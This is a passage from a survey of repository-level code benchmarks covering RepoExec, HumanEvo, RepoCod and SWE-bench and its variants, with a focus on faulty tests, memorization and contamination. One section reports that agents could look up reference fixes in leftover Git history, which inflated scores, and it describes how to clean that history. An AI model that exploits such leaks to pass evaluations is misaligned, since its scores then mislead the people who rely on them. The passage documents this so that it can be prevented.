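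As with Recall@k, code that behaves correctly can score low. If a model's version of `fine` calculates the late days itself instead of calling `days_late`, Hai and colleagues would count this against the model because duplicated code is harder to maintain. If the library later changes its rule for counting late days, a developer will have to remember to change it in two places. This is a reasonable objection even though the code works.

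Wrong code can also have a high DIR, since DIR only checks for the helpers' names. GPT-4o mini had a DIR of 74.75% and solved 30.29% of the tasks, while CodeLlama-34B-Python had a lower DIR (68.85%) and solved 40.93%. The wording of the prompt also affects DIR. With explicit instructions added to the prompt, DeepSeek-V3's DIR fell from 80.35% to 62.58%, but its pass@1 only fell from 42.00% to 41.71%, a difference of one task (the percentages fit 350 graded tasks, not 355).

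### RepoExec in 2026

Recent papers use RepoExec for a harder test, in which a search program must find the useful code in the repository before the model writes the function. Le-Anh and colleagues, some of whom also worked on RepoExec, tested GPT-4.1 mini this way. It solved 21.58% of the tasks with no context and 43.55% with their search method, Hydra.

Hydra combines a search for functions whose text resembles the description with a small model that predicts which functions, classes and variables the target will need. On RepoExec, text search found 54% of the true dependencies and the small model found 92%, though only about one in nine of the items the model returned was a real dependency. The gain was largest for variables such as `DAILY_RATE`, where the share found rose from 32% to 92%.

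Finding many more dependencies improved results only slightly. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B writing the code, switching from text search to the small model raised pass@1 from 20.79% to 21.97%, and combining the two raised it to 23.32%. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B may have been distracted by the irrelevant items, or it may have failed for reasons that more context could not fix.

*Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches again during generation whenever a classifier predicts that the model has reached a decisive point. Its best pass@1 on RepoExec was 18.59%, with CodeLlama-13B, which scored 9.80% without any search. The 8.4% improvement reported in the abstract is a relative gain in pass@5 for a different model, from 27.04% to 29.30%.

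CodeLlama-13B-Python, a closely related model, had reached 38.65% when Hai and colleagues gave it the true dependencies. The two experiments also differ in other settings, but a gap this large suggests that a RepoExec score means little without a description of the context given to the model. Neither 2026 paper tested a current frontier model, so these scores don't show how hard the benchmark is today.

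### How reliably a program can find Python dependencies

All these measures rely on a correct list of dependencies, which is hard to guarantee in Python. Suppose a function receives an object `item` and calls `item.fine(today)`. If several classes in the repository have a `fine` method, a parser cannot always tell which one the call will reach, because Python decides that when the program runs. Code can also start another part of the project through a system command, so there is no ordinary function call for the parser to find.

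Running the code solves part of this problem. To find which tests depend on each function in their benchmark, RepoCod, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Replace Programmers for Coding?*, parsed the tests and traced them as they ran. Then they replaced each function with one that always fails and reran the project's whole test suite. Any test that had passed and now failed must depend on that function, directly or indirectly. The method is thorough but slow, and like RepoReasoner's traces, it misses untested code.

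A language model can also read a function and list what it calls. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explore a repository one function at a time. The model sees a function's code and its file's import statements, names the functions it depends on, and then chooses which of them to read next. Liu and colleagues found that the model sometimes invented functions and sometimes listed functions from Python's standard library, such as `re.match`, as if they belonged to the project. They therefore discard any name they cannot find in the repository. This removes most inventions, but `re.match` would pass this check if the project had its own `match`.

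The main advantage of their full system is speed. It was 7.4 times as fast as RepoScope, which maps the whole repository first, although it used about two and a half times as many tokens. On CoderEval, Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 49.48% when the system followed the chain of helpers and 46.52% when it didn't, a difference of about seven tasks.

### HumanEvo: restoring the repository to an earlier date

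Searching a whole repository can turn up code that the original programmer did not have, a problem that RepoExec's original prompts mostly avoided. In one example from Le-Anh and colleagues, the task is to write `snake_case_to_camel`, and text search finds `camel_case_to_snake`, which does the reverse. The reverse function is a very useful example to follow, but whoever wrote the first of the two functions did not have one.

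Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards more realistic evaluation of LLM-based code generation*, argue that most repository benchmarks have this fault because they show the project in its latest version. In their example, developers added the function `register_lookup` to a project in 2019 and the almost identical `register_instance_lookup` in 2022. A model asked to write the first function can nearly copy the answer if it sees the second. Later code can also reveal how the target function is used. If the lending library gained a reminder program containing `round(loan.fine(today), 2)`, a model would learn that `fine` takes a date and returns a number.

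The latest version can also put a model at a disadvantage, because developers may since have deleted code that the original author could consult.

HumanEvo, the benchmark Zheng and colleagues built in response, has 200 Python and 200 Java tasks. The team collected 12,039 pull requests from popular projects and kept merged ones that added both new functions and tests. It ran the tests with and without the new code, and kept 400 pull requests in which at least one test went from failing to passing. For each task, people then chose a new function from these changes and rewrote its description. For every task, HumanEvo restores the repository to the last version before the function was added and takes the model's context from that version.

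HumanEvo's annotators sorted its tasks into three dependency levels. Standalone functions are defined as in CoderEval, intra-class functions use other code in their class, and inter-class functions use code elsewhere in the file or in other files. The inter-class level therefore doesn't separate cross-file dependencies from those within a file.

The table shows how many tasks GPT-4 solved in 2024 when text search supplied the context. The paper gives no results for standalone functions, so that row is the total minus the other two levels.

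| Level | Python, latest version | Python, restored version | Java, latest version | Java, restored version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 13 | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| Intra-class | 23 | 20 | 5 | 3 |
| Inter-class | 33 | 24 | 25 | 18 |
| All 200 tasks | 69 (34.5%) | 53 (26.5%) | 41 (20.5%) | 29 (14.5%) |

Restoring the repository lowered the score of every model tested. GPT-4 solved 15 Python tasks only with the latest version and no Python tasks only with the restored version. For Java, the counts were 16 and 4, so old code missing from the latest version sometimes mattered, but much less often than code added after the restored version.

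The paper's main finding is that using the latest version of the repository inflates scores by 10.0% to 61.1%. These percentages are relative falls from the inflated scores, across several ways of choosing the context. The smallest fall is from 30.0% to 27.0% (3 percentage points), and the largest is from 18.0% to 7.0% (11 percentage points).

Zheng and colleagues also conclude that success falls more on functions with broader dependencies, since it fell by about 14% on intra-class tasks and 31% on inter-class tasks. But the number of solved standalone tasks also fell across all seven models, by about 27% in Python and 22% in Java, close to the falls for inter-class tasks. (The Python figure is less certain because the paper's counts for the three levels add up to 210 tasks instead of 200.) A standalone function needs no helpers from the project, so later code must have helped in some other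 way, probably by providing similar functions to imitate.

Most of the inflation appears within a few releases of the function being added. HumanEvo repeated the Python experiment with each of the next ten minor releases of every project. CodeLlama-7B solved 44 tasks with the restored version, 56 with the fourth release after it and 58 with the tenth. Using young repositories, as EvoCodeBench does, would therefore not remove the problem.

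The choice of version had little effect on comparisons between models. GPT-4 came first in both languages with either version, and the order of the Python scores changed only slightly. The latest version is also realistic for some work, because a developer who rewrites an old function can see all the code that calls it. HumanEvo's objection applies to benchmarks presented as measuring how well a model adds new functions. Restoring old versions also does not prevent contamination through training data, since HumanEvo's code dates from before 2023.

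Taking a separate snapshot for every task is a lot of work. *Time-Consistent Evaluation of Hierarchical Code Graphs for SWE Agents* (2026) instead uses one snapshot per project, taken at a cutoff date, and tests systems on 50 pull requests merged afterwards. This also keeps out all later code, but the later pull requests may rely on helpers that developers added after the cutoff, which the snapshot won't contain.

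### RepoCod: larger projects

RepoCod has 980 tasks from 11 popular Python projects, which average 2,610 files. Its reference solutions average 332 tokens, almost four times the length of DevEval's, and 50.8% of the tasks need code from another file. GPT-4o, the best of the ten models that Liang and colleagues tested in 2024, solved about 27%.

RepoExec compares different amounts of dependency code, while RepoCod compares dependency code with other kinds of context. On RepoCod, GPT-4o solved 22.8% of the tasks when shown every function the reference solution calls and the code just above the target function. It solved 26.8% when shown the rest of the target's file, and about as many when shown functions found by text search. For a long function, an example of how the project handles a similar job may help more than the functions it needs to call.

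Liang and colleagues also report that GPT-4o solved 41.1% of the tasks where text search found most of the dependencies, compared with 20.3% of those where it found none. The tasks on which search succeeds are probably easier to begin with, since GPT-4o solved only about 17% of the tasks that have dependencies even when it was given all the called functions.

Even on self-contained functions, adding context found by text search raised GPT-4o's score from 23.6% to 39.3%. RepoCod uses each project as it stood in October 2024, so some of that gain may come from code written after the target function. Repeating the experiment with each project restored to its state before the target function was written would show how much.

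### Later commits in SWE-bench

In SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug fixes, the model works as an agent, running commands in a copy of the repository until it has a solution. The files are in their state before the fix, but the test environments originally kept later commits (saved versions in the project's Git history), including the fix itself.

An agent could find the reference solution in the repository's later history with a single `git log` command. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the history is stored inside the environment. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a remedy for training environments, which is to delete every branch and tag that leads to later versions, remove the links to the online repository, and then erase the commits that nothing points to any more. Grading still works because the benchmark stores the reference solution separately. SWE-bench Verified,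 a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, now comes with the later history removed.

Some related benchmarks still included later repository history in 2026. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compares the public environments of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, with cleaned copies. Removing the later history lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.45% to 50.58%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 3.66 points and GPT-5.4's by 3.32. In SWE-bench-Multilingual, only the Python environments had been cleaned. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that none of eight models scored higher after a full cleanup, and that Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points.

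Some models gained much more than others because they looked through the history more often. Such a leak can therefore change which model ranks first, even without deliberate cheating.

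## SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified: tasks from issues and merged fixes

Most of the benchmarks described so far give a model a function's name and inputs and ask for its body. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) gives the model a GitHub issue and the whole repository, and asks it to work out what to change. It became the standard test of coding agents, and in 2024 OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released a human-checked subset, SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI advised other developers to stop reporting scores on that subset because it had found faulty tests and signs that models had memorized the answers.

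### From a complaint to a task

An issue is a message on a project's GitHub page that reports a bug or requests a feature. Jimenez and colleagues looked for merged pull requests that resolved an issue. The issue's text becomes the task description, and the pull request supplies the rest of the task in the usual way.

The hidden tests are either fail-to-pass or pass-to-pass. Suppose a user of the lending library reports that the program treats 26 December as an open day. A developer adds the date to `is_holiday`, together with a test that 26 December is a holiday. That test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, so it is a fail-to-pass test. An existing test that 25 December is a holiday passes on both, so it is a pass-to-pass test. Pass-to-pass tests are included to detect fixes that break something else.

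An answer must pass all of a task's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, all from the test files that the developers edited.

The projects average 438,000 lines of code, but the median reference solution edits only about 15 lines in a single function. In 2023, the best model tested, Claude 2, solved only 1.96% of the tasks when a text search selected the files in its prompt.

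### Twelve repositories

Jimenez and colleagues started with the 100 most downloaded PyPI packages and collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 repositories. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that edited a test file. They installed each project and ran the new tests before and after the change, dropping a candidate if anything failed to install or run, or if no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

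| Repository | Subject | Pull requests | Candidates | Tasks | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| django | web framework | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 | 37.1% |
| sympy | symbolic algebra | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 | 16.8% |
| scikit-learn | machine learning | 15,159 | 1,169 | 229 | 10.0% |
| sphinx | documentation | 4,931 | 645 | 187 | 8.2% |
| matplotlib | plotting | 16,545 | 1,057 | 184 | 8.0% |
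| pytest | testing | 5,147 | 750 | 119 | 5.2% |
| xarray | labelled data arrays | 3,416 | 812 | 110 | 4.8% |
| astropy | astronomy | 9,469 | 1,016 | 95 | 4.1% |
| pylint | code checking | 3,848 | 787 | 57 | 2.5% |
| requests | HTTP requests | 2,344 | 84 | 44 | 1.9% |
| seaborn | statistical plotting | 1,004 | 203 | 22 | 1.0% |
| flask | small web framework | 2,434 | 107 | 11 | 0.5% |

As in DomainEval, the shares reflect which tasks passed the filters. Matplotlib had almost as many pull requests as Django but ended up with fewer than a quarter as many tasks.

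Libraries for science and data supply 45% of the tasks, web libraries 39% and programming tools 16%. No repository is mainly about databases, cryptography, games or mobile apps, although Django contains some database code. Of the 905 web tasks, 850 come from Django, so they measure a model's skill with Django quite precisely but give almost no information about other web frameworks.

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are even more concentrated in a few repositories. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that Django supplies nearly half of the 500 tasks, while the five smallest repositories together supply about 8%. If a model scores ten points higher on Django than on the other repositories, its overall score will be almost five points above its score on those others.

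### The 2024 human review

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers checked 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks, with three developers reviewing each task. They rated from 0 to 3 how underspecified the description was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another serious problem.

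The reviewers flagged the descriptions of 38.3% of the tasks and the tests of 61.1%. In one scikit-learn task, a user reports that the `copy` option has no effect. The hidden test requires a warning that the option will be removed, in the exact words the developers agreed on in a discussion the model cannot see.

In total, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540. To choose the final 500, it kept as many as possible of the tasks that should take an engineer more than an hour and picked the rest at random. Only 45 of the 500 are in this harder group, while 196 should take less than 15 minutes.

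GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Verified is somewhat easier, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected when impossible tasks are removed.

One objection was enough to remove a task, so a fault survived only if all three reviewers missed it or thought it minor. Even so, if each reviewer independently has a 50% chance of noticing a subtle fault, all three will miss it one time in eight.

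The tasks that passed the review usually involve only a small part of a repository. *RepoMirage* (2026) reports that more than 80% of them require edits to only one file, and that GPT-5 opened three files or fewer in 88% of the tasks it solved. These counts may understate the tasks' dependencies, because a model that already knows Django can skip files that a newcomer would have to read.

Some issues also contain the answer. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of 251 fixes by a GPT-4 agent on SWE-bench, in which 32.67% of the issues included the complete solution. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that some Verified issues spell out the fix and name the files to change. Brand and Denain do not count this as a flaw, because people who report bugs often suggest fixes. The tasks are realistic in that sense, but solving them shows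 little more than an ability to follow instructions.

### The 2026 audit

By early 2026 the best scores on Verified were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to problems with the tasks. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

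They found material faults in 59.4% of these tasks. The table converts OpenAI's percentages into numbers of tasks.

| Result | Share of the 138 | Tasks | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| overly strict tests | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| tests of behaviour missing from the description | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| other faults | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| all material faults | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |
| no material fault found | 40.6% | 56 | 11.2% |
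| not audited | – | 362 | 72.4% |

The audit therefore found faults in about 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% figure does not apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI chose tasks that were likely to be faulty. The other 362 tasks probably have few overly strict tests, since o3 passed them consistently. They could still have low-coverage tests, which make a task easier to pass, so a search through o3's failures would not find them.

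### The pylint and sympy tasks

One of the overly strict tests belongs to pylint. A user asks for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, to show the types that programmers write beside a function's inputs. The developers' fix included a new helper, `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
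```

The issue doesn't mention that name. If a model puts the same logic in a function called `read_type_hint`, the import fails and Python runs none of the tests in the file. The answer then counts as wrong even if pyreverse draws the diagram correctly.

Jimenez and colleagues tried to filter out this fault by removing tasks in which the new tests caused an import error on the old code, because a model cannot be expected to guess the names of new functions. The old pylint code has no `get_annotation`, so the filter should have caught this task. OpenAI doesn't explain how the task passed the filter and the three human reviewers.

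The sympy task has an underspecified description. The function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers *x* such that

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p$$

meaning that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user reports that `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` misses the answer 0. Both 0⁵ and 17² leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17, so 0 is indeed a solution. A model can fix this by checking whether *a* is divisible by *p* and, if so, adding 0 to the results.

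But the developers' pull request also resolved two other issues. According to its release note, it also made the function work with composite moduli (non-prime values of *p*, such as 15). The hidden tests cover all three issues, but the description contains only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the reported bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

Jimenez and colleagues write that they joined the text of all the issues a pull request resolves. That step evidently failed here, and three reviewers again missed the mismatch.

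### How reliable the count of 82 is

Brand and Denain reached a lower figure in June 2025. They examined 40 of 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved and, judging deliberately strictly, found 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of Verified was faulty. The two reviews examined different sets of tasks, and what can reasonably be inferred from a description is partly a matter of opinion.

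*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports another check, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR asked maintainers of three of the projects to review 31 AI-written fixes that had failed the tests. The fixes covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one issue.

This result is compatible with OpenAI's audit, since a fix that fails an overly strict test can still be wrong. The sample is also small, with a 95% interval for one in 27 of about 1% to 18%, and its three projects (scikit-learn, sphinx and pytest) do not include Django, sympy or pylint.

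### Tests that accept wrong fixes

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looked for the opposite fault, low-coverage tests. It used GPT-4o to write extra tests and ran them on fixes that had already passed. When a fix and the reference solution behaved differently, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests were to blame. The study found 26 Verified tasks with insufficient tests. On these tasks, 92 of the 584 fixes that had passed were wrong.

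In one of their examples, a curve-fitting function in seaborn must handle missing data. The original test has missing values in both *x* and *y*. An IBM agent removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. Its fix passed the original test but failed when only *x* had missing values.

Yu and colleagues also found mistakes in the program that reads the test logs. For instance, it sometimes mistook a line of explanation for a test's name and so missed the real one. Together, the two problems had let through 169 wrong fixes on Verified. Correcting them changed the ranks of 24.4% of the leaderboard's entries.

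Running only the test files that the developers edited lets further mistakes through. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined this weakness using fixes from three systems. According to *What's in a Benchmark?*, it found that an average of 7.8% of passing fixes were incorrect. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which describes a method of strengthening the tests, estimates that one in five "solved" fixes is wrong. Such estimates depend on the added tests being fair, and tests based on a reference solution can be too strict, as with RepoExec.

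Maintainers apply a higher standard than any of these tests. METR had four of them review 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what wrote each one. They would not have merged about half of the fixes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the original human fixes that were mixed in. Some objections were about style, which SWE-bench isn't meant to measure, but others were that the fix did not solve the problem or broke other code.

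### Asking models what they remember

OpenAI's second complaint was contamination. Half the issues in Verified date from 2020 or earlier, according to Brand and Denain, so the fixes have had many chances to appear in models' training data. OpenAI had already written in 2024 that large models were likely to be contaminated on these tasks.

To look for direct evidence, it had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. GPT-5 was given the task's identifier, description, reference solution and hidden tests. It had 15 turns and could change its questions, the other model's general instructions and the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had come out. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

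GPT-5.2 received the identifier of a Django task and part of its description, which said that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. It named the right file and function and wrote the condition that the developers had added, `if username is None or password is None`. OpenAI describes this as the exact reference solution, but GPT-5.2 put the condition in the wrong place. The function first looks for the username under another name, such as an email address, and GPT-5.2's version returns before that step. Sites that pass the username under the other name would reject valid logins.

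Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from astropy and the four lines of code below it, which the developers' fix had removed. The question had already specified which behaviour the fix stopped. The quoted lines were also in astropy's public code before the fix, and an agent working on the task would see them when it opened the file. The answer shows that Claude had memorized some of astropy's code, but it is weaker evidence that Claude had memorized the fix.

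The clearest evidence comes from Gemini 3 Flash. Given only a task identifier, it described a bug that let usernames end with a line break and wrote the complete fix, including the correct line numbers. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z` in two regular expressions, because `$` also matches just before a final line break. The identifier doesn't contain enough information to deduce this, so Gemini must have seen the fix or a copy of it.

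### What recall does to a score

Recall of this kind proves exposure, but a model may be able to solve the same task without having seen the fix. Many programmers could find the `\Z` fix in a few minutes from the description alone. OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks produced strong recall, or whether models did better on those tasks. A failed probe is also weak evidence that a model never saw a fix, since a different question might have prompted the model to recall it.

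Tasks that require unstated details provide better evidence that memory raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new Django option called `edit_only`, which the task description does not mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added such an option around version 4.1. The model may have learned this from Django's release notes rather than from the benchmark, but either way, that knowledge supplied the missing detail. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score.

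Later scores show the same thing on a larger scale. If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. An online reference page, also titled *SWE-bench*, lists 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Even if that model solved every other task, it must have passed about 51 of the 82. It may have remembered the missing details or guessed them, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too harsh.

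Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, compared Verified with similar tasks that models were less likely to have seen. They showed ten models only the project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 was right on 76% of the Verified tasks, but on only 59% of newer issues from the same projects and 55% of issues from seven other popular projects. (These figures come from the paper's chart. Its text gives 53% as the upper limit for the other projects.)

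Clearer descriptions probably explain only a small part of the difference. Verified's descriptions had passed a check for clarity, which should make the file easier to guess, but o3 also reached 69% on SWE-bench tasks outside Verified.

Liang and colleagues also gave models the code just before each edit and asked them to continue it. Depending on the model, at least one continuation exactly matched the developers' edit in 11.7% to 31.6% of the Verified tasks. They did not repeat this test on newer tasks, so it is unclear how many of these edits a model could have written without having seen them.

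Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on scores most directly in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They disguised the repositories by renaming files and functions, reordering definitions and rewriting the code near the bug, and they reworded the descriptions. The programs still behaved the same way and had the same bugs.

| Model | Original Verified | Disguised | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
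| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

Gemini's fall is the largest partly because Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall.

For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the description lowered them by at most 2. This suggests that scores depend more on familiarity with the project than on memorized task wording. On one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, and submitted the same fix both times. Familiarity with Django would also help a company whose software uses it, but it will not carry over to private code that was not in the model's training data.

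Part of the fall may have nothing to do with memory, because the disguise can replace informative names with misleading ones. It could turn `QuerySet` into `LedgerSuite`, for example, which would mislead even a reader who had never heard of Django. Chen and colleagues checked for this with 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 with the disguise and 19 without it, which they take as evidence that the disguise does not make tasks harder. But a fall proportional to the one on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, and chance could hide a difference that small.

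### The case for keeping the benchmark, and OpenAI's stake

Ofir Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, rejects the argument that public data makes the benchmark invalid. He argues that models do not memorize the answers, because scores started near zero. This is good evidence about the models of 2023. Most of the fixes were already public when Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks, and when given the right files, it did about as well on fixes from 2023 as on older ones.

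It is weaker evidence about later models. In the continuation test by Liang and colleagues, the exact-match rate rose from 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus.

Others keep using Verified with a warning. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the research organisation labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still runs 484 of the tasks. Epoch AI also removes the later project history, where agents could otherwise look up the fix. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7 included a footnote that memorization checks had flagged some of the problems.

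A low score can still be informative because contamination mostly raises scores. A new system that solves only 40% of these well-known tasks is probably weak. Differences of a few points near the top mean much less, because 82 doubtful tasks could account for them.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in which benchmarks people trust, because it sells models that compete on Verified. METR notes that Anthropic's models held the top score for most of the benchmark's history, so dropping it removed a comparison that often favoured a rival. But OpenAI was criticizing a dataset it had helped to create, it reported contamination in its own GPT-5.2, and independent researchers have found similar problems. OpenAI's advice to switch to SWE-Bench Pro lasted only five months, until its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken.

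Ganhotra mainly objects that OpenAI published its conclusions without the label for each task. With the list of 82 tasks, other researchers could check the engineers' judgements and recalculate old scores on the remaining 418.

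## SWE-Bench Pro: harder tasks and the gap between description and tests

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) had introduced this benchmark for Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. The researchers wanted larger tasks from code that models were unlikely to have seen in training. They also rewrote the task descriptions so that the hidden tests would not reject valid answers.

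### Three sets of repositories

The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, divided into three sets.

| Set | Source | Repositories | Tasks | Average per repository | Who can see the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | open-source projects | 11 | 731 | 66 | anyone |
| Held-out | other open-source projects | 12 | 858 | 72 | Scale AI |
| Commercial | startups' private code | 18 | 276 | 15 | Scale AI |

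The public tasks are in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Many come from complete applications, such as Open Library (the Internet Archive's book catalogue) and NodeBB (forum software). Deng and colleagues took at most 100 tasks from each repository, so none supplies more than 14% of the public set, whereas Django supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified. They also write that every repository contributes at least 50 tasks, but this cannot be true of the commercial set.

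The reference solutions in SWE-Bench Pro change an average of 107 lines across 4.1 files. The benchmark excludes edits of only one or two lines, which are enough to solve 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The average may exaggerate the size of a typical task, because the paper reports only "over 100" tasks with more than 100 changed lines. A minority of very large changes probably pulls the average up. The paper also states that every task involves several files, but its results include single-file tasks.

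### Licences and private code as protection

The public and held-out sets contain only projects with copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL). These licences let anyone use and change the code, but whoever distributes a changed version must publish its source on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect AI companies to leave such code out of their training data to avoid legal trouble. Scale AI's blog post *SWE-Bench Pro* describes it as "code that models haven't been trained on".

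That is too strong, since a licence doesn't stop anyone from downloading the code. There are also signs that the code was in models' training data. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note to the model's score on the public set saying that labs had found evidence of memorization. Anthropic's memorization warning for Claude Opus 4.7 also covers SWE-Bench Pro.

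The held-out repositories are also public, so models may have trained on them too. Keeping those tasks secret protects against the narrower problem of developers tuning their systems to the published tasks. A much higher score on the public set than on the held-out set could be a sign of such tuning. But Scale Labs will not put held-out results on its public leaderboards, according to its web page *SWE-Bench Pro*.

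The commercial set has the strongest protection, because Scale AI bought the code from startups that had never published it.

### Longer descriptions

While SWE-bench starts from an issue, SWE-Bench Pro starts from two consecutive versions of a project, the second of which fixes a bug or adds a feature. There may be no issue to use as a description, so people write the description from the developers' commit messages, pull requests and discussions.

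The first part is a problem statement in the style of a GitHub issue. The second is a list of requirements that gives details the tests check, such as the exact text of an error message. If the tests call new or changed functions, an interface section lists their names, locations, inputs and outputs. For the pylint task in SWE-bench Verified, this section would have included the name `get_annotation`.

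One public task is to add Google Books as a backup data source for Open Library. The problem statement explains that the existing sources often have incomplete records for books with 13-digit ISBNs. According to the requirements, the program must log a warning and skip the book if Google returns more than one match. The interface section lists `fetch_google_book`, which takes an ISBN and returns Google's reply, or `None` if the request fails.

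This much detail helps keep strict tests from rejecting correct answers, but it also makes some of the design decisions for the model. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) includes a scale for how much of the reference solution a text reveals. Level 0 covers only names and locations, and level 1 describes behaviour. Level 2 reveals the method, including the names of helpers that the solution calls internally. At level 3, a reader could turn the text into code with little thought.

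Another Open Library requirement is that `stage_from_google_books` save its results with `Batch.add_items`. This names an internal helper, so it seems to belong at level 2, although Deng and colleagues write that their requirements don't leak solutions.

The team also tested the models without the requirements and the interface section. GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the fall to tests that reject valid alternatives, but some of it could also come from losing the design help. The only way to separate the two causes would be to check by hand whether the failed answers worked.

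In either case, the tests accept only a narrow range of answers, so a task is fair only if the person who wrote the requirements noticed everything the tests check for.

### Public and commercial scores

The first scores depended heavily on how long the models could work. The paper gives one set of public results with a limit of 50 turns and $2 per task, and another with much higher scores. Scale Labs says its later runs allowed 250 turns and had no cost limit. In the table, "high" and "medium" are settings for how much GPT-5 reasons.

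| Model | Public, 50 turns | Public, later runs | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9% | 41.8% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 23.3% | – | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | – | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | – | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | – | 3.6% |

Deng and colleagues contrast the best public score, 43.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with commercial scores below 20%. This exaggerates the gap, because the commercial runs probably had the 50-turn limit. Scale Labs compares the commercial scores with the lower public scores. In that comparison, GPT-5 (high) scores about ten points lower on private code and Claude Opus 4.1 about five points lower. Chance could easily explain the drop for Claude Opus 4.1, but not the drop for GPT-5.

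Memorization of the public code could explain some of the difference. But the startups' code may also be harder to work with, for instance because it has less documentation. The two sets share no repositories, so the scores can't show how much each cause contributes.

More recent commercial scores are scarce. Morph, a software vendor, reported in September 2026 that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored highest on both sets, with 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the commercial ones. If those figures are right, a 2026 model can solve about half of the tasks whose code was never public, so memorization of the public repositories can't explain most of the progress since 2025. The higher limits explain some of it.

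### The rise from 23.3% to 80.3%

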